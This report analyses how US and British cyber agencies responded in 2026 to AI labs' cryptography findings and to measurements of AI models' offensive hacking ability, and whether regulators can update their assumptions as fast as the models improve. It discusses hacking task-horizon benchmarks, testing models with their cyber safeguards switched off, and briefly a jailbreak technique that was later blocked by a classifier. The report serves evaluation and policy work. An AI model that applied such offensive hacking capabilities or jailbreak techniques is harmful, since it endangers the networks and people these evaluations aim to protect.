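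Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, and Otto both presented the NSA's warning as following Anthropic's research. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more careful, pointing out that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left the lattice standards unchanged. The confusion mattered because the discovery in Anthropic's paper gave people a reason to hesitate over the new standards, while the one behind the NSA's warning gave them a reason to adopt the standards faster.

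Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, clarified to reporters on 3 December that the discovery behind the American warning concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid, but wouldn't name the algorithms. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the US agencies had been referring to weaknesses the two companies had found separately.

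The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, but didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Those methods aren't currently approved for US national security systems anyway. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributes a claim to the NSA that it never made.

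The warnings didn't move any of the main deadlines:

- From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA's warning came 30 days before this existing rule was due to start.
- Under an order Trump signed in June, US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.
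- Britain still wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030.

They did give organisations another reason to meet those deadlines. Some had put off the work because useful quantum computers might never be built. Whitehouse rejected that excuse and said the deadlines "aren't optional."

The work is urgent even without an immediate threat, because hostile states are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a ministry needs four years to switch to new encryption and its files must stay secret for ten, a file it sends just before the switch must stay safe until fourteen years from now. A weakness that nobody can exploit today could be exploitable by then and expose the file.

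The NSA warned that some hardware bought now might later need replacing, which would add to the cost. For systems that can't yet switch to post-quantum encryption, the agency suggests using stronger versions of existing methods in the meantime. Most people have little to do. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and automatic updates will bring it to most people's devices.

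### When companies know before agencies

Governments have usually warned companies about secret threats, but in this case two companies told the US government, which told Britain through classified channels. When reporters asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery, he referred them to the NSA.

The agencies could warn the public only because the developers had chosen to tell them. The developers say they reported the weaknesses promptly but won't publish exact dates, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). So outsiders can't check how long the agencies kept using an outdated assumption. The agencies don't learn about AI only from developers, though. Chichester, an NCSC official, told Expert Insights that the British government was using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months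 to uncover.

The companies' plans provide some evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years. They now aim for mid-2027, more than three years before Britain's deadline for its most important systems, and plan to move their own critical systems even sooner. They have modern systems and plenty of engineers, and may want to look careful, so their earlier target doesn't prove that the official deadlines are too late. But people deciding how fast to move their own systems have little other evidence.

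The companies also consulted officials on what to disclose and when, which was sensible because a careless announcement could have helped attackers. But the people who wrote the public warnings had therefore been negotiating with the companies whose findings they described. The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the "private holding" of two laboratories and a few officials. Others may soon have it too. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs", and a rival with a similar model could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.

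### Whether warnings should say more

Vague warnings can be harmful. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The companies' joint statement neither named nor ruled out the mathematics that Bitcoin's security depends on. Bitcoin rose by about 3 percent around the time of the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

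The NSA's two messages on 2 December also seemed to contradict each other. In one, it joined CISA in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat, and in the other, it called the discoveries a significant threat. Both can be true, because a weakness that is harmless to most people this year may still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades. The agencies could have explained this in a sentence. The labs' joint statement was clearer. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took it as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

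Officials and developers have a good reason for secrecy here, because details would help attackers. People can usually discuss a software flaw safely once most users have the patch, but replacing encryption takes years. A hostile state that learned only the algorithm's name would know where to direct its mathematicians and AI models.

The same argument doesn't justify the vagueness of the Five Eyes statement. In December the NSA kept the discovery secret but told operators what to do, such as listing where they use encryption and setting aside equipment they can't upgrade. In June the agency heads gave only general advice, although much of the evidence was already public. AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview and CISA had published its three-day deadline, so repeating either wouldn't have helped an attacker.

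The charge of alarmism is weaker, at least against the NCSC, because its most serious mistakes were to expect new capabilities too late, and some of the most alarming claims in 2026 came from headline writers. But when officials call every development urgent, a hospital can't easily tell which warning justifies hiring four more people. Officials could help by stating the old assumption beside the new one. A hospital could budget for a warning such as "We used to expect attacks within two weeks and now expect them within three days, so patch machines on the internet first."

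## Whether agencies can update as fast as the models improve

A warning that replaces an old assumption with a new one is useful only while the new one holds, and how long it holds depends partly on how fast models get better at hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two models had exceeded that trend as well.

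### How AISI measures the pace

A cyber time horizon is the length of hacking task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a human expert would need. AISI works it out in three steps:

1. It gives a length to each task in its set of short hacking challenges. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the length of the rest.
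2. It runs the model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each, and records how often the model succeeds.
3. From these results it estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. It would be longer at a 50 percent success rate, because the model sometimes completes tasks that are too long for it to complete reliably. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the 50 percent figure, but reliability matters more to one whose first failure will set off an alarm.

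To find the doubling time, AISI plots the horizons of each period's best models against dates and fits an exponential curve. AISI described its eight-month figure as an upper bound. The 4.7-month figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

AISI calls the change an acceleration, and it probably is one, but the two estimates also differ in start date and method. The first covered progress since early 2023 and relied entirely on experts' guesses about how long tasks take. A curve that starts later, when progress was already faster, will be steeper even if the pace hasn't changed in the past few months.

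The newer estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving any one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI later tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than the estimate implied, and couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

### Other estimates

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, with a 50 percent success rate and a limit of two million tokens.

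Lyptus also fitted a curve to models going back to 2019 and got a doubling time of 9.8 months. The endpoints roughly match that figure. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, which is between eight and nine doublings in seven years, or one about every ten months. The study therefore supports either figure, depending on where the curve starts.

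The best models in the study were GPT-5.3 Codex, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 3.2 hours. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes Lyptus as saying that both models were above both curves. When Lyptus raised the limit to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain of that size would take about ten months, but Lyptus got it from the same model by letting it use more tokens.

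The level of the horizon varies even more between studies. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported that the best models of June 2025 had a horizon of six minutes at 50 percent success. At the same success rate, AISI put it at more than an hour by the middle of that year. Peters gave each model only one try at a task and used different tasks from AISI's. An official who hears that models can now do "one-hour" hacking tasks therefore needs to know which study the figure comes from.

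The studies agree more closely on the pace. Peters found a doubling time of about five months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's software engineering results. METR is a research non-profit whose method both Peters and Lyptus borrowed. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because the studies share a method and test many of the same models.

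More recent results show continued progress but don't give a new doubling time. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Irregular's test of long attacks, about two months after Sol's release. But a success rate can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100 percent, and converting it into a task length requires knowing how long each attack would take a person. AISI doesn't estimate horizons from its cyber ranges either, because it had only two in May.

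### What a doubling time implies

If the doubling time stays the same, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d), where t is the elapsed time and d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of eight months, a year contains one and a half doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
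| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |

The difference between AISI's two estimates is modest over six months but very large over two years. Suppose an agency writes a two-year plan when the best model has a horizon of 16 minutes. If the doubling time is eight months, models should be able to do two-hour tasks by the end of the plan. If it is 4.7 months, they should be able to do nine-hour tasks, a full day's work for an expert.

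Over two years, even AISI's narrow range of doubling times, 4.1 to 5.0 months, gives growth of between 28 and 58 times. The NCSC's latest assessment of AI and hacking looks ahead to 2028, so the NCSC had to judge how fast models would improve over roughly this period, whether or not it used a curve.

Longer horizons matter most to organisations whose defences used to require days of skilled work to get through. They add little danger for the many organisations already open to attacks that take an expert less than an hour, so a horizon that is 34 times longer doesn't mean 34 times as many break-ins.

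### Why the curve is not a forecast

AISI wrote that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve summarises a small number of models. The method doesn't identify why those models improved, so the curve can't show whether the causes will continue. Progress could slow if training costs rise too far, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

Recent experience is a good reason for caution. An official who used the eight-month figure in November would have had to replace it in February, and by May would have found the replacement too slow. Both errors were in the same direction, but the next one may not be.

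Developers have also misjudged the pace. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a similar model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Axios thought GPT-5.5 had come close within weeks, but this overstated its abilities, since Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits. By late June, however, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which did come close, so even six months looks too long.

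Agencies also need to know when models will reach a particular level of danger and how they will perform against defended systems in the real world, and AISI said its evidence doesn't show either. The doubling time is more useful for deciding how often to check an assumption. Even if nobody can predict what a review will find, an annual one is probably too infrequent if the horizon may double in under five months.

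### How long official decisions take

The next table compares how long official decisions took with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months (about 143 days). The third column shows how much the horizon would grow during each step.

| Step | Time | Growth in horizon | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI assess Kimi K3 after its release | 7 days | 1.03 times | Scores beside those of other models |
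| CISA issues its patching directive after Trump's order | 8 days | 1.04 times | Criteria and deadlines |
| Commerce imposes and withdraws the export order | 18 days | 1.09 times | Letters, but no test results |
| AISI publishes its results after testing GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | 1.09 times | Results, method and limits |
| Longest government review before trusted partners get a model | 30 days | 1.16 times | No findings from the first review |
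| US agencies design the testing framework | 60 days | 1.34 times | An outline |
| Illinois's frontier AI law, from signature to first duties | About 5½ months | 2.3 times | The full law |
| Federal agencies prepare for CISA's patching deadlines | 180 days | 2.4 times | The start date |
| Experts draft the EU's code of practice | About 9 months | 3.8 times | Several drafts and the final text |
| Illinois's law, from signature to first audits | About 17½ months | 13 times | The full law |

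The Illinois figures leave out the time the legislature spent on the bill. Drafting the EU code took from the end of September 2024 to July 2025, and enforcement began more than a year later.

By this measure, governments were often fast enough. The framework is dated 31 July, one day before its deadline. The horizon would have grown by about a third in the meantime. CISA had 30 days to issue its directive and took eight, though it had probably started drafting before Trump signed the order.

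The long delays come after officials make a decision, when others have to carry it out. Federal agencies got 180 days to prepare for CISA's new deadlines, more than 20 times as long as CISA took to issue them. Models could improve more in those six months than they did in all the time officials spent designing the framework, writing the directive and settling with Anthropic.

Statutes and codes take the longest but may also go out of date more slowly. The EU's rules require a developer to test its model and reduce serious risks, which would still make sense if the model were four times as capable. A law that set a maximum score on a particular hacking test could be useless before it took effect.

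### Fast decisions with little evidence

The US government moved quickest when it used powers that didn't require it to explain its decisions. It published no evidence for the export order on Anthropic's models or for its request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, so outsiders can confirm that both decisions were quick but have no good way to tell whether they were right.

Britain's AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it finished testing, the same time Commerce took to impose and withdraw the export order. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin reported, and published on 1 December. The NCSC updated its advice the same day. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. The NCSC added that such attacks would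 probably be detectable and that the tests didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The comparison is a little unfair to Commerce. AISI had already built the test, and its report didn't stop anyone from selling a model, so a mistake would have done less harm. Commerce may also have had intelligence it couldn't publish, and details of a working jailbreak would have helped attackers. But once Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, Commerce could have described at least that part of its case with much less risk.

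Agencies can also publish quickly when a foreign developer gives them little notice. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, British and American agencies published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July. That was a week after the model came out and four days before its developer's deadline for publishing the weights. The assessment was preliminary, but it gave scores that other researchers could compare with their own.

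Publishing the reason for a change also helps the agency with its next revision. If officials record that they shortened a deadline because models had begun to complete a certain kind of attack, they can check later whether criminals started using models for such attacks. Without a stated reason, a new official has to guess what evidence would justify changing the deadline again.

### What slows agencies down

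Tests quickly become too easy for new models. The longest of AISI's short challenges takes an expert 12 hours, and by May, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon without limiting them to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, but the results understate what the new ones can do. On its cyber ranges, where it allowed up to 100 million tokens, AISI found that models would probably have done better still with more.

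Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took five months to build. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon more than doubles in that period, which helps explain why two models beat the range on its first use. If the next test also takes five months to build and is to stay useful for a year afterward, AISI has to design it for models with a horizon about 12 times as long as today's. Longer tasks also take more expert time to calibrate. Timing three experts on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, well over a year of one person's work. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

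Keeping test questions private helps prevent models from learning the answers during training. In July, NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Private data makes a high score more believable, but a model can still become good enough to get nearly everything right.

A model's abilities can also change without a new release, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Better supporting software has a similar effect. In its review of AI trends, AISI reported that the best outside software raised success rates on SWE-bench, a programming test, by almost 40 percent in late 2024. It also found that the newest models with only basic software didn't overtake the previous generation with the best software. These results cover programming rather than hacking, and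 the gap has since shown signs of closing, but a government that tests a model once before release could miss such gains.

Staffing and access to models limit how often anyone can retest them. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range took only four days, but AISI first needed OpenAI to provide an unreleased version with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI expects to test other developers' models on the range. The independent assessors that the Federation of American Scientists wants for the American system would bring more staff but would add another step to each review.

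Classifying a test result slows the people who have to act on it. If the NSA finds in a secret test that a model can break into a common type of firewall, someone has to decide what CISA may tell hospitals. State officials and most allied regulators can't use the test to check their own rules. But a secret test may stay useful longer, since developers can't train their models on it. The NSA could keep the questions secret and still publish the date of each test and whether its view of the risk had changed.

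### Ways to update faster

Agencies could retest important models on a schedule. If the best model's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 between quarterly tests and 5.9 between annual ones. Quarterly tests would also catch improvements made to a model's tools after its release. They would take staff away from testing new models, so an agency might repeat only a few tests that current models can't fully solve. Irregular's benchmark is one such test, since no model Irregular has reported on has solved a challenge in the hardest category.

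Testing on a fixed schedule works badly when progress comes in jumps. Two unusually strong models arrived in April, and a government that tested in March and June would have missed them for two months. A capability trigger avoids this by tying an action to a result rather than a date. CISA could announce, for example, that it will shorten certain deadlines once any open-weight model completes a whole attack on a network with basic protections.

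OpenAI already uses its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold as a trigger for its own models, and it acted on Astra when it could not rule out, from early tests, that the model had reached that level. Acting on this standard is faster than waiting for proof, and it suits a developer that can delay its own product. But a government that banned models on the same basis could ban almost any model, because a weak or saturated test can't rule out much.

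Triggers also depend on somebody running the test as soon as a model is available. Standing access would make both scheduled tests and triggers more practical, because an agency could test each new version without negotiating for it first. AISI's voluntary arrangements with some developers come close to this. However, every extra copy or account with the safeguards off increases the risk of theft. An agency could reduce that risk by testing on the developer's servers instead of holding the weights.

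Expiry dates would be easier to introduce, since they require no new tests or powers. An agency would publish each assumption with a date by which it must confirm, change or withdraw it. The NCSC did something similar after the fact in December, when it said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date. A date on the advice itself would have been more useful to an organisation that finished its analysis in November 2025. If the agency misses the date, the old rule should stay in force so that, for example, a patching deadline does not lapse by accident.

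Agencies can also apply what they learn when they buy software. CSIS wants the federal government to work with frontier developers on a security baseline for the software it buys, and to raise that baseline as attackers' tools improve. Software companies usually sell the same product to other customers, so a higher baseline could also protect hospitals that don't read government warnings. The change would take effect slowly, since agencies don't replace most of their software every year.

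### Rules that change too often

One objection is that people can't follow a rule that keeps changing. If CISA rewrote its patching directive every 4.7 months and gave agencies 180 days to prepare each time, each version would be replaced before it took effect. A hospital that had just hired four people to meet a three-day deadline would reasonably be annoyed if the deadline changed again a few months later. Some organisations would stop trying to comply and wait for the next version.

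This objection is strong against rewriting the duties but weaker against updating the information that goes into them. CISA's directive keeps the same criteria while the list of urgent flaws changes constantly. Once an agency can patch within three days, adding a flaw to the list requires no new policy or training. The NCSC's advice is similarly stable. In December, the NCSC changed how fast organisations should patch but acknowledged that the advice itself wasn't new.

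Agencies don't need to respond every time the length of task that models can complete doubles. A council with an old login page that a criminal could break into in ten minutes should fix it whether models can do eight-hour or 16-hour tasks. Agencies could impose new duties only when evidence changes what a sensible organisation would do, and publish a notice otherwise. They should also state what each change would cost, because making every hospital pay five times as much for patching requires better evidence than asking hospitals to take an unused server offline.

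### How to tell whether agencies are keeping up

Agencies could record four dates for every important change in their assumptions: when they first had good evidence, when they changed their view, when they told the public, and when most affected organisations had acted. For the NCSC's December advice, the first three fall within about three weeks. Nobody knows the fourth yet. If all four dates usually fall within the current doubling time, agencies are keeping up. If the first three are close together and the fourth is a year later, faster tests and warnings won't help much, and the money should go to the organisations that have to act.

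The record would also have to include changes that proved unnecessary, because otherwise an agency that warned about every model would look like the best one. Outside researchers could judge each change after a year, using reported attacks and later tests. The NSA could publish how long each American review took and whether it led to new advice, without revealing the tests.

The pace should become clearer if AISI measures the horizon again with tasks much longer than 12 hours. Between February 2026 and February 2027, the horizon should grow by a factor of about 2.8 if the older estimate was right, or about 5.9 if the newer one was. A factor well above 5.9 would mean that the two April models were the start of a faster trend, and that even a six-month expiry date may be too long.
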